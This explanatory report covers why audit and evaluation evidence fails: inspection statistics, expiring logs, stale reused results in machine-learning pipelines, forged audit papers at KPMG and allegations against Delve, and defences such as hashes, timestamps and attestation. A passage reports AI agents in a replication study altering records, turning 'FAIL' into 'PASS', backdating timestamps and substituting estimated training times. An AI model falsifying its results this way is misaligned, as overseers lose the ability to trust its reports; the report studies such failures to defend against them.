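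The study also looked at the peer reviews that US accounting firms must undergo every three years, in which other accountants check a sample of their work. If a firm does any benefit-plan audits, the sample must include at least one. Of the 105 deficient audits in the study, 96 came from firms with a clean "Pass". Nearly all firms get that rating, so this alone doesn't show that the rating is worthless. Seven of the ten audits from firms rated "Pass with Deficiencies" were deficient, compared with about a third of those from firms with a clean pass. A poor rating may therefore be a useful warning, but few firms get one.

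The AICPA has argued that peer review assesses a firm as a whole, and that one bad audit in a minor line of business may not justify a lower rating. The department replies that someone hiring an auditor for a plan will probably read "Pass" as evidence that the firm can audit plans. The department's argument is stronger where clients are concerned, because firms don't have to tell them about reviewers' private criticisms.

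### Missing evidence and wrong conclusions

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of US public companies, objects to readers treating an inspection failure as an accounting error. It points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 resulted in a restatement, meaning that the company had to correct accounts it had already published. BDO, which performed that audit, also changed its opinion on the company's controls to say they were ineffective. A PwC client also restated its accounts, but for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

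Corrections were also uncommon in earlier years. Inspectors failed 131 audits by EY, KPMG, PwC and BDO in 2023 and 2024 combined. Companies corrected their accounts or their reports on controls in connection with those inspections in 11 cases, or about 8%.

The PCAOB states in every report that a failing file does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. But it adds that its inspectors often can't tell, because they see what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's books or managers. The other 120 cases are therefore a mixture of accounts that were right and accounts that nobody could check. For the same reason, inspectors could pass a convincingly falsified file.

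In the grant study, 54 of the 63 unacceptable audits were substandard, and the files for all 54 lacked evidence of the work needed to support an opinion on at least one major programme. Some auditors protested that they had done the work but not written it down. The inspectors general replied that this might be true, but government auditing standards required auditors to document it in the file.

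The grant study found that 9.4% of the large audits and 6.3% of the others had reports that wrongly listed at least one grant programme as having had the full audit required for a major programme. The inspectors general attributed this to carelessness. They considered it among the most consequential errors they found, because readers would rely on an opinion that no audit supported.

The Labor Department compared auditors' files with professional standards and did not re-audit the plans. The $928 billion it describes as "at risk" is the total assets of the plans whose audits were deficient. The department did not find that any of this money was missing or misstated.

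None of the three programmes measured how often the audited accounts were wrong.

### Published research

Scientists have re-checked published findings on a similar scale. In the largest recent project, SCORE, 865 researchers examined claims from the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

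One part of SCORE repeated the original analysis on the original data, which is what recomputing means for controls. The Center for Open Science reports that about half of the claims evaluated came out precisely the same. Missing records were a large obstacle here too. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced* says that most results can be reproduced when the data and code are available, but most papers do not share them.

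Another part collected new data, which is closer to a re-run. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For 151 claims (55.1%), the new study again found a statistically significant result in the original pattern. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

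Both success rates are close to half, but the failures have different causes. If the same data and analysis give a different number, someone has probably made a mistake or failed to describe a step. If new data give a different answer, the original researchers may have done everything correctly but got their result by chance, or the effect may depend on circumstances that have changed. Some disappointing results were also to be expected because the project repeated only positive findings, which are more likely than others to have benefited from chance.

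### Why the rates can't be ranked

Tyner and colleagues also found that between 28.6% and 74.8% of their replications succeeded, depending on which of 13 definitions of success they used. The audit programmes differ at least as much in what they count. For instance, adding the "limited reliability" audits to the unacceptable ones raises the grant study's failure rate from about 36% to 51%.

The failure rate also depends on how much of each audit is examined. The Labor Department looked at 17 areas of each audit, and a major deficiency in any one failed the audit. If each area had an independent 2% chance of a major deficiency, 29% of audits would fail. An inspector who looked at only three of the same areas would fail about 6%. The PCAOB looks at only part of each audit, which lowers its failure rate, but it concentrates on risky companies and difficult areas, which raises it. Nobody has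 measured how far these effects offset each other, so the figures of 8% and 30% don't show that listed-company audits are better.

Trends within one programme are only slightly safer to interpret. The PCAOB changes the mix of audits and topics it inspects from year to year, and cautions against comparing its results over time or between firms. The PCAOB (2026) is consulting an outside council about how it inspects audits and reports results, and any resulting changes could make the 2025 figures harder to compare with later ones. A new auditing standard for benefit plans took effect just after the year the Labor Department studied, so the department will assess auditors against different rules in its next study.

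The most reliable comparisons are between groups in the same random sample, where the reviewers used one definition throughout. The Labor Department found the gap between occasional and frequent plan auditors this way, but its study doesn't show whether practice makes auditors better or better firms attract more of the work.

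## Why does evidence stop being reproducible as time passes?

Old evidence causes two problems. Some of it can no longer be reproduced because the log was deleted, the system was retired, the software changed or someone left the company. Other evidence can still be reproduced but is stale, because the system or process it describes has since changed.

Suppose a company closes a departing employee's email, payroll and door accounts in March and logs the closures. If the log is lost in April, a reviewer in December can't reproduce the March result, even if the company still closes accounts in exactly the same way. Keeping a copy of the log would prevent this. A copy wouldn't be enough, though, if the company introduced a customer database in June and nobody added it to the closure list. The reviewer could then reproduce the March result, but it wouldn't show that people who leave in December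 lose access to the database. Someone would have to notice the change and test the control again.

### Lost records and software that no longer runs

Many systems delete their logs long before an annual review. Microsoft stores activity logs for Entra ID, its service for managing staff accounts, for seven to 30 days, depending on the customer's licence. Buying a better licence later doesn't restore old entries, and Microsoft says nobody can recover expired data unless the customer had already archived it. If 300 people leave a company at an even rate over a year, and a reviewer on December 31 has only 30 days of logs, about 25 of the account closures still have a log entry. In a random sample of 54 closures, about 50 would count as missing evidence.

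Software companies face a similar problem with the automated checks they run before a release. GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, used to keep the records of these checks for more than 400 days. Since October 1, it has kept them for the period set in the customer's general retention setting, which is 90 days by default (GitHub, *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses*, 2026). Customers can extend this to 400 days for private projects but not beyond 90 for public ones, and a longer setting applies only to new records (GitHub, *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*). Even 400 days can be too short for an annual audit, since a record made on January 1 would expire on February 5 of the following year.

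When the records survive, the software needed to use them may not run. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), researchers tried to run 39 cases of research software, each frozen at a fixed version, on current systems. They could evaluate 13, or 24 after limited repairs. They caution that a failure today is not direct evidence that the original was irreproducible when published. Likewise, if a program won't start, a reviewer should record that the re-check could not be attempted, not that it produced a different result.

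*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists typical causes, including missing data files, statistical software that the reviewer doesn't have, and code written for an older version of a library. Storing the program in a container, a package that includes the libraries it needs, solves part of the problem. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) built containers for research notebooks, which combine code with its results. Even in environments that ran successfully, 238 notebooks (53.7%) scored in the lowest reproducibility band, 0.0 to 0.2. A container can't supply a login to an outside service, for example, or make a program draw the same random numbers twice.

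Some programs need unusual hardware that later becomes unavailable. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025) adds that old software can develop security holes, so a reviewer may have to run it under special conditions. It also describes programs that become unusable because nobody recorded enough about their purpose. Controls have the same problem when staff leave. If only one administrator knew which query produced the list of leavers, the company may be unable to rebuild the list after that person goes, even if it kept every log.

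### Six conditions for reusing an old result

AI developers change their systems often, and repeating every test after every change is expensive, so they reuse earlier results. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when this is safe. In its design, a planner program chooses which controls to repeat, and a separate gate program decides whether the developer may release the system. The gate never uses the planner's output, so a faulty planner can cause unnecessary work or delay a release but can't allow the release of an untested system.

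The gate accepts a stored result only if it meets six conditions. The table applies them to the refusal test from earlier sections, in which a model refused 194 of 200 dangerous requests.

| Condition | What the gate checks | Example of evidence it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised signature | Someone the policy authorises signed the result, and nobody has edited it since | The team that built the model certifies its own test |
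| Current rules | The test's listed inputs, age limit and authorised signers are the same as when it ran | A pass under rules that the developer has since replaced |
| Same context | The intended use, setting and risk level match those of the planned release | A pass for an internal tool, reused for a public chatbot |
| Matching inputs | The model, the 200 requests and every other listed input have the same digital fingerprints | A pass for an earlier version of the model |
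| Age limit | The result has not expired | A two-year-old pass under a one-year limit |
| Passing status | The recorded result is a pass | An honest record of a failed test |

The release as a whole must also follow the developer's current policy and have a valid result for every control that policy requires at that risk level.

This gate blocked eight of the nine manipulations and faults the researchers tried. A gate that required only that the planner's chosen tests pass blocked one. A third gate, which checked that each mandatory result was signed and passing and that the release named the current policy, blocked three but accepted a genuine signature from a team certifying its own work. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and assumed that authorised signers report honestly, so the scores show that the checks work as designed, not how well they would stop someone determined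 to cheat.

The full gate missed a fairness test whose definition of the groups to compare had changed. Nobody had listed that definition among the test's inputs, so the gate did not check it. The old result had a valid signature, matched every listed input, was recent enough and recorded a pass.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla express the requirement with two sets. For a control k, D(k) is the list of inputs that someone has declared, and D\*(k) is everything that can actually change the control's result. Reuse is safe only if the list covers everything:

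D\*(k) ⊆ D(k)

A gate can compare today's inputs with the list, but it has no copy of D\*(k) to compare the list with. An undeclared input therefore defeats all six conditions. Even if the list is complete, the result has to follow from the listed inputs without any randomness, or the developer has to apply the same statistical rule to old and new results.

The PCAOB lets a financial auditor rely on last year's test of a fully automated control if the surrounding IT controls still work and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed. But it warns that the control may depend on other files. For example, a program that calculates interest can stay the same while someone changes the table of rates it reads, and an auditor who checks only the program will miss the change.

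### How often the lists are incomplete

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied how common undeclared inputs are in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing machine-learning work. A DVC pipeline divides the work into stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. The developer lists each stage's inputs in a file, and DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or one of its listed inputs has changed.

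The researchers compared project versions across 38,083 commits, or saved changes, checking each version against the one before. For each stage, they checked whether DVC would have rerun it or reused the old result. They then used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find the other code that the stage imports and the settings files that it names. They counted a reused result as stale if any of that code or those settings had changed, ignoring edits to comments and formatting.

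DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of the stage runs needed to repeat everything, but it reused at least one stale result in 3.3% of commits (95% interval 2.4% to 4.5%). This affected 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%) at least once. Incomplete dependency lists were much more common than stale results. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of the stages that ran Python code left some of their own project's code off the list. Most of these omissions did no harm, because the missing file rarely changed without a listed one changing too.

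Reused results were most often stale in evaluation stages, which produce the evidence people use to decide whether to release a model. Of the reused evaluation results, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. Evaluation stages made up 15% of the stages examined but 29% of the stale ones. The researchers identified these stages by words such as "test" or "score" in their names and commands. Counting only the stages that formally record metrics or plots, they found that DVC reused a stale result in 0.9% of commits.

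A stale result can still be correct if the change made no difference to it. The researchers examined a random sample of 40 flagged commits by hand and confirmed an undeclared input in 36. In 14 of the 36, the change had plausibly altered the result. In the other 22 it had not, for example because someone had only added a function that the stage didn't use. The analysis had flagged the remaining four by mistake. Applying the rate of 14 in 40 to all the flagged commits suggests that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that was probably wrong for the new version.

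One of the 14 cases closely resembles the refusal test. A developer had rewritten the standing instructions for AI agents in a benchmark, but the evaluation's list of inputs did not include them, so DVC would have reported the old scores for agents that now had different instructions.

The 3.3% is a lower bound in one respect, because static analysis misses data from outside the project and files whose names are determined only when the program runs. Counting changes to the surrounding software environment raises the figure to 13.2%, but the code alone doesn't show which of those changes affected a result. The figure also describes public projects, many of them coursework or personal experiments, and most commits are not releases. Companies may keep better or worse lists. The rate was similar across the subsets tested, between 3.0% and 4.8%, but the subset of projects with at least five GitHub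 stars contained only 22 pipelines, and its interval ran from 0.6% to 10.3%.

### The Cook County property model

One affected pipeline belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office, a public body whose area includes Chicago. The office uses a machine-learning model to produce initial home values, which feed into property taxes. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ccao-data/model-res-avm*, describes a separate script for each stage. One stage estimates the value of every home, and the next evaluates the estimates, including whether the office values similar homes consistently and treats cheap and expensive homes alike.

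Until August 2024, the pipeline's input lists included data and settings but not scripts. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla describe a one-line change to the evaluation script on January 24, 2024. The old line capped each estimate at 1 before calculating the fairness statistics, so a home valued at $300,000 would have entered the calculation as $1. The new line set a minimum of 1 instead, which left the $300,000 unchanged. This correction could change the statistics completely, but DVC was not tracking the script, so its standard command would have reused the old statistics, and a gate that checked every listed input would have accepted them.

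The researchers found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024 (31%), and in 50 of them the evaluation was stale. The maintainers then added each script to its stage's list, and the researchers found no stale reuse in the next 141 commits. This is good evidence that the missing scripts caused the problem, but weaker evidence that the lists are now complete, because the study traces imports through Python code and these stages are written in the R language.

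The study doesn't establish that the office ever relied on the wrong statistics. Its documentation says that staff can also run each script on its own, without DVC, and someone may have done that after the correction. The office stores the outputs of every run permanently, so a reviewer with access could compare the statistics from before and after January 24. But storing the outputs would not have prevented staff from mistaking the old result for a current one.

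### Running the flagged stages again

In the manual audit, the researchers judged whether a change could matter. To measure the effect directly, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun flagged stages, running each one twice on the version before the change and once on the version after it. If the first two outputs agree and the third differs, the change altered the result. If the first two disagree, the stage's output varies even without the change, so the third output proves little.

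They chose projects that should have been easy to run, with the necessary data included and no need for a network connection or specialised chips. They sampled 40 of the 124 events that qualified.

| Outcome | Events |
|---|---|
| All three runs finished, and the two earlier outputs agreed | 3 |
| The two earlier outputs disagreed | 4 |
| The stage ran before the change but failed after it | 1 |
| The code stopped with some other error | 11 |
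| The required software would not install | 6 |
| An input file was missing | 5 |
| A software package was missing from the project's list | 5 |
| The code tried to use the network | 2 |
| The project's files could not be extracted | 2 |
| The stage ran but produced none of its listed outputs | 1 |

The change altered the result in one of the three completed tests. In that test, a project that predicts which customers will leave had added 13 features to a settings file that its data stage used but didn't list, so DVC would have kept the old data table. The output stayed the same in the other two tests. These results show that reusing stale output can change a result, but three tests are too few to show how often, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

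The failures are more informative because a missing file or package shows that the list was incomplete. As the evidence ages, the missing item can prevent a reviewer from repeating the old result and allow the developer to reuse that result after the item has changed. Some of the other failures may be due to the test conditions, since the researchers used only one version of Python and limited each run to three minutes.

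### Why patching one gap at a time works badly

One defence is to repeat a random share of the reused tests and compare the new results with the old. If a developer repeats 10% of them at each release, then by the zero-failure rule an undeclared input must change in 29 releases before the chance of missing it falls below 5%. This assumes that every stale input changes the output. If only 35% do, as in the audit, the chance of catching a gap at each release falls to 3.5%, and the number of releases needed rises to 85.

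Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated this defence on the actual sequence of changes in the 714 pipelines. When developers repeated 10% of reused stages and added each missing input they found, the number of commits with stale results fell by 22%, or by 12% if only 35% of stale inputs changed the output. Each repair fixed one entry on one list, while developers kept adding new files that were missing from other lists. When a project instead responded to its first discovery by listing all imported code automatically, the number fell by 55%. It fell by 87% when projects did this from the start.

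Listing imported code automatically also costs little, as the study's comparison of rules shows.

| Rule | Share of stage runs carried out | Commits with stale results | Including changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the developer's list | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code automatically | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and the software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
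| Repeat everything after any change that is on no list | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 87% probably overstates the advantage. The study used imported code to decide which results were stale, so a rule that tracks imported code was bound to do well. Repeating a test can also reveal inputs that static analysis can't see, such as a change in data from outside the project, but the simulation didn't count this benefit. Developers have good reason to use both automatic lists and repeated tests, because the lists remove the common gaps with little effort, and an unexplained difference in a repeated test is a sign that the lists are missing something else.

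The same reasoning applies to account closures. If a reviewer finds that the closure list omits the customer database, the company would do better to generate the list from its purchasing records or login service than to add only that database. Systems bought later would then appear on the list without anyone having to remember them.

### When to re-check

Existing rules rely heavily on expiry dates. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, introduced new rules in June 2026. For its second-highest class of certification, FedRAMP (2026) requires the provider to have checked its application package within the previous seven days and an independent assessor to have finished its assessment within the previous three months. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor may update it by reviewing only what has changed since.

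Reviewing only the changes saves work, but the assessor must recognise which changes matter, and the review can miss an undeclared input just as a gate does. The nine-month limit is therefore useful even when nothing seems to have changed. After certification, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a new independent assessment every year. On the programme's older route, each assessment may cover only some controls, but every applicable control must be assessed at least once every three years, and any with negative findings must be included in the next assessment.

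Financial auditors have a similar three-year limit. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)* (2016) says an auditor may rely on an earlier test of an unchanged control but must test it again at least every third audit. If a relevant change has occurred, or the control addresses a significant risk, the auditor must test it in the current year. The standard also suggests shorter intervals where a control is largely manual or key staff have changed.

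An unchanged control can also stop working because its surroundings have changed. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts and becomes ineffective when negative amounts start to appear. A trigger that monitors changes to the program won't detect this, so controls need expiry dates as well as triggers.

Expiry dates and triggers don't help if the records disappear first. The FRC tells auditors to consider, when they plan their timing, that a company may later overwrite its electronic files. The longest safe gap between re-checks is the time the system keeps its records minus the time the reviewer needs to collect them. If the system keeps logs for 30 days and collecting them takes five, the reviewer can wait at most 25 days. A review on the first of each month would be too late for some cases, because the log of a closure on March 1 could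 be gone by April 1. The reviewer can finish the re-check later if someone independent of the control copies the relevant log entries in time.

The table combines these rules into a schedule for the account closures and the refusal test.

| Event | When to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The system will soon delete its records | At most every 25 days for 30-day logs | Copy the entries for every closure, then retrace a random sample |
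| A listed input changes, such as the model version or the systems that staff can use | Before relying on the old result again | Repeat the control |
| Something changes that is on no control's list | Before the next release | Repeat every mandatory control, and correct the lists |
| The person who runs a control is leaving | Before their last day | Have a colleague reproduce a recent case from the written instructions alone |
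| The last re-check found a failure | At the next re-check | Include the control even if it isn't due |
| The developer reuses old results | At every release | Repeat a random 10%, and investigate differences too large to be chance |
| Nothing appears to have changed | After three months for a manual or high-risk control, or a year for a stable automated one | Repeat the control in full |

The 25 days are calculated, but the 10%, the three months and the year are judgments that an organisation should adjust as it learns. If full repeats keep finding results that went stale well before their expiry dates, the dates are too late or the triggers are missing changes. Repeating every mandatory control after an unlisted change takes the most work, since that rule required 54.7% of stage runs in the DVC study. Better lists reduce how often this is needed. Any re-run of an AI test also has to happen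 before the developer withdraws the model.

Organisations should keep expired results. A refusal test from last year can't justify releasing this year's model, but it may be the only evidence of what the developer knew when it released the old one.

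## How can a reviewer tell that evidence was not invented or altered?

Evidence usually goes missing or becomes stale through neglect, but people also invent and alter records. The resulting file can be complete and consistent, so a reviewer may retrace every entry and recompute every total without finding anything wrong.

### Documents created for the inspectors

In 2017 the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, inspected KPMG's audit of Carillion, a British construction and services company that collapsed in January 2018. According to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022), KPMG staff gave the inspectors minutes of year-end meetings and a paper on how the team had chosen which construction contracts to test, presenting both as documents from the audit. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG* explains that staff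 had created them during the inspection, several months after the audit.

*The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal’s Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023) describes how staff passed the documents off as genuine papers accidentally left out of the file. Auditors do forget to file things, so an inspector can't assume that every late document is a forgery. City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor ‘should have questioned’ manager’s instructions, tribunal says* reports that an assistant manager was told to copy the minutes into an old document. Doing this can give new text an old creation date.

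An independent tribunal found misconduct by all five people accused over the Carillion minutes. It found that four had acted dishonestly and the assistant manager without integrity. It did not uphold a further allegation about the content of the minutes. Minutes can therefore be false evidence even if they describe the meeting accurately, because readers rely on them having been written at the time. The tribunal also found that, during an inspection of KPMG's audit of another company, Regenersis, staff had produced a paper that falsely stated they had done certain audit work.

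The complaint did not allege that the audits were poor or that the accounts were wrong. The FRC investigated the Carillion audits separately and announced further penalties in *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023).

The inspectors missed the false documents. Highley and colleagues quote the tribunal as saying that the misconduct came to light only because KPMG reported it. The FRC opened its investigation in November 2018 and added Regenersis in July 2019, about four years after that inspection. KPMG's fine was reduced from £20 million to £14.4 million because the firm reported itself, cooperated and made admissions. Such discounts give firms a reason to come forward, which matters when inspections miss forgeries. Because some forgeries may never be found or reported, the number of known cases is a poor guide to the total.

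### The allegations against Delve

Many companies ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps suppliers prepare for this audit. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claims to work for one of Delve's clients alleged that the company had given clients minutes of board meetings that never took place, and had written auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

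The author analysed 575 files from a leak in December 2025, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the reports, and an ungrammatical phrase about "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* describes 493 of the reports as near-identical. The search doesn't establish that, because two reports can share a sentence and differ elsewhere. The author also alleges that everything except the client's signature, short description, network diagram and organisation chart came from a template.

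Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that its pre-filled documents are only starting points for clients to edit, and that similar wording is normal when many companies adopt the same controls. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the founders called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standard. He said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, but this is not an admission of fraud.

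Delve's point about similar wording is a reasonable answer to the shared sentence but is less convincing for shared test results. The leak included 259 "Type II" reports, which cover how controls worked over a period. According to deepdelver, every one stated that the auditor could not test a control on staff changes because no significant changes had occurred. If each client independently had a 95% chance of no such changes during its period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.95^259, or about one in 590,000. With a 99% chance for each client, it would be about 7%, so the result depends heavily on how strictly one defines "significant".

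The repeated results could also have been placeholders for auditors to replace, since Kaushik described the leaked files as drafts. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether the auditors had tested anything.

Mondaq describes the dispute as still unfolding. WeMoral mentions a class action, which would be an allegation, not a finding. Neither reports a ruling by a court, a regulator or the AICPA, the accountants' professional body.

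### Genuine scores, altered records

AI agents can produce the same kind of false evidence. In *ReproBridge*, the study in which agents repeated machine-learning experiments, one agent computed genuine scores but submitted altered records with them. A "FAIL" had been changed to a "PASS", and file timestamps had been backdated. A reviewer who recomputed the scores would have found them correct and might therefore have trusted the altered records too.

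In a second case, the agent replaced measured model training times with estimates. The execution records showed that three training rounds had taken about 32.5, 53 and 92 seconds, but the submitted files listed 206, 335 and 579 seconds, which the agent had calculated by scaling up measurements from part of the data. The agent had edited the files eight to 17 minutes after the program finished, and they no longer matched a separate capture of the program's output. The original times would also have counted as successful, so the agent gained nothing by replacing them. A reviewer who looks for falsification only where there was a motive would probably have skipped these files.

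In one full round of tests using the original researchers' code, the four agents produced 3,473 numbers that matched the expected results. The study's main AI auditor rejected 330 of them (9.5%) because the agent had, for example, copied a value or measured the wrong thing. When the agents had repaired code and clear instructions, the auditor rejected only 39 of 3,859 (1%). Giving people or agents a workable way to do the task may therefore prevent more false evidence than warning them not to produce it.

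Two human reviewers checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid. The main auditor had missed eight of these and wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid ones. The reviewers judged what the agents had done, not whether they had intended to deceive.

### Four technical defences

A cryptographic hash is the digital fingerprint mentioned in earlier sections. A program reads the whole file and calculates a short string from it. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file contains one line or a million transcripts. Changing one letter in the file gives a very different string, and the method is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same string. The reviewer calculates the hash on receiving the file, stores the hash where the file's owner can't reach it, and later calculates it again and compares the two.

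Comparing file sizes can miss changes that comparing hashes detects. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), a paper mainly about grading auditors' independence, reports figures from a company that repeatedly checked public web pages. Of 298 pages whose hash had changed between visits, 294 were exactly the same size.

Once a reviewer has recorded a file's hash, they can detect later edits, such as a "FAIL" changed to a "PASS". This doesn't work if someone controls both the file and the stored hash, because they can replace both. The hash also contains no date, so it can't show when the file was written.

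A trusted timestamp adds a date to the hash. The organisation sends the hash to an outside timestamping service, which never needs to see the file. The service adds the current time and uses a secret key to sign the hash and time together. Anyone can then use the service's public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the hash or the time. The file dates shown on a computer are much weaker evidence, because whoever controls the computer can change them.

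Timestamps stop people from passing off new documents as old ones. If KPMG had timestamped every paper when it finished the Carillion audit, staff could not have obtained a matching timestamp for minutes they wrote during the inspection. But a timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain time. A developer could prepare one file showing a pass and another showing a failure, timestamp both, and later produce whichever suited them.

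An append-only log makes it harder to tamper with evidence unnoticed. People can add entries to the log but can't remove any without detection. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing, deleting or inserting an earlier entry changes the root. The operator regularly sends the root to outside witnesses, who keep copies and check that each new version only adds to the previous one. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare this to certificate transparency, the public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Proving that a record belongs to a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, so the method also works at scale.

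Without the witnesses, an operator could delete an embarrassing entry, rebuild the log and present the new root as the original. If a developer ran a refusal test five times and reported only the best result, a witnessed log would still contain the other four entries for a reviewer to ask about, provided the test software logs every run when it starts. A run on another computer, outside the logging system, would leave no entry.

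Attestation from protected hardware is the only one of the four defences that can show how a result was produced. An attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, of what produced a record and from which inputs. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. The reviewer first approves a test program and records its hash. The processor loads the program into the protected area and hashes it. The program runs the test and hashes its inputs and outputs. The processor then signs all these hashes with a key that the reviewer can trace to the manufacturer. The reviewer checks the signature and confirms that the program's hash matches the recorded one. Including a random number chosen by the reviewer prevents the organisation from resubmitting an old result.

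This stops someone from inventing the output of a test that never ran. However, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that nobody has compromised the hardware or the outside witness. If the AI model runs on another company's servers, the attestation shows that the approved program sent the requests and stored the replies, but it doesn't identify the model that replied unless those servers also provide an attestation.

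The table shows how the defences apply to several kinds of falsification and error, assuming the organisation used each defence when it made the original record.

| What went wrong | Hash | Timestamp | Witnessed log | Attested execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes "FAIL" to "PASS" afterwards | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Staff write minutes months later and backdate them | No | Detects it | Detects it | Doesn't apply |
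| A developer reports the best of five logged runs | No | No | Detects it | No |
| A developer invents the results of a test | No | No | No | Detects it |
| Staff write minutes on the day for a meeting that never happened | No | No | No | Doesn't apply |
| The HR system supplies a wrong leaving date | No | No | No | No |
| The logging software cuts off the end of a transcript | No | No | No | No |

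Organisations that keep files for many years also need to renew these protections. A signature becomes much less useful once someone can forge it, so the organisation should use newer methods to add a new timestamp while the old one is still secure.

### False or partial from the beginning

The bottom three rows of the table have the same cause. Hashes, timestamps and logs protect a record only from the moment someone creates it, and they protect a false record as well as a true one. An administrator could write that they closed an account at 11:00 when they hadn't, then hash and timestamp the note within a minute. If the Regenersis staff had written their false paper during the audit, it would have passed all three checks.

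Attested execution helps with part of this problem because it ties the output to the program that ran. If a leaving date is wrong or a scoring rule is faulty, the program can still produce a wrong answer with a valid signature.

A record can also be accurate but cover only part of an event. The company in Ghanem and Al-Bander's example had made 4,734 checks of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would read. The other eight were compressed pages that the software had cut off at the same limit and that grew beyond it when unpacked. Even if the company had hashed, timestamped and attested all these readings correctly, a reader would still have had evidence about only the beginning of the page.

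An AI test can fail in the same way. Suppose a logging program keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each answer, and a model writes a refusal at least that long before giving dangerous instructions. The stored transcript will contain only the refusal, and its hash will still match whenever a reviewer checks it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. For the account closures, this might read, "Export completed; all 300 leavers on the HR list; contractor's door system excluded because the contractor did not release its log." If a record doesn't state its coverage, a reviewer should draw conclusions only about what it directly contains. The statement can be false, so the reviewer still needs to compare the list of leavers with payroll and look for suspicious signs, such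 as many files of exactly the same size.

### Cheap checks

Reviewers can do a lot without special hardware. The most useful check is usually to compare a record with a second source that its author doesn't control. If minutes describe a meeting with an overseas office, that office should have its own calendar entry, emails or notes. KPMG handed over emails and other documents written at the time, which the tribunal described as fundamental to its decisions, according to Highley and colleagues. Reviewers can also detect falsified AI transcripts by comparing them with the model provider's stored copies.

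The reviewer can do this for a random sample and apply the zero-failure rule, as long as the second source would expose every invented record. Two documents that the same person wrote, or two reports that draw on the same HR system, don't count as separate sources.

Looking for duplicated text takes even less time. The reviewer removes names and dates from a batch of records, then searches for long identical passages, repeated spelling mistakes and results that never vary. Before the Delve allegations appeared, an audit director at Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that some providers' SOC 2 reports were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman sells audits, so it has an interest in criticising cheaper rivals, but anyone with several reports from the same provider can check the claim.

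Identical descriptions of a control may come from a shared template, so the reviewer should focus on the parts that ought to differ, such as dates, exceptions and test results. Mondaq suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should invite scrutiny. Varied text is weak evidence of honesty, because a language model can write 300 differently worded descriptions of account closures that never happened.

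Requests without notice leave less time to create or alter records. The Carillion staff wrote their documents after the inspection had begun. A reviewer can copy the complete file on the first day, before asking questions that would reveal its gaps. Retrieving paper records or reaching staff on leave takes longer, so a delay is not proof of wrongdoing, but the reviewer should note when they asked for each item and when it arrived.

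If a document turns up later, the reviewer should treat it as new unless outside evidence shows that it is older. Staff may still have useful information about work they forgot to record. They can write it down in a note, date the note the day they write it, and state that it is from memory. The reviewer can then decide how much weight to give it.

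## Can an AI evaluation be run again with the same result?

Even when every record is genuine and complete, a reviewer who reruns an AI evaluation usually won't get exactly the same result. The score will often be slightly different, and sometimes very different. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the reviewer can't rerun the evaluation at all. Retracing and recomputing are more dependable because they use stored outputs, which stay the same.

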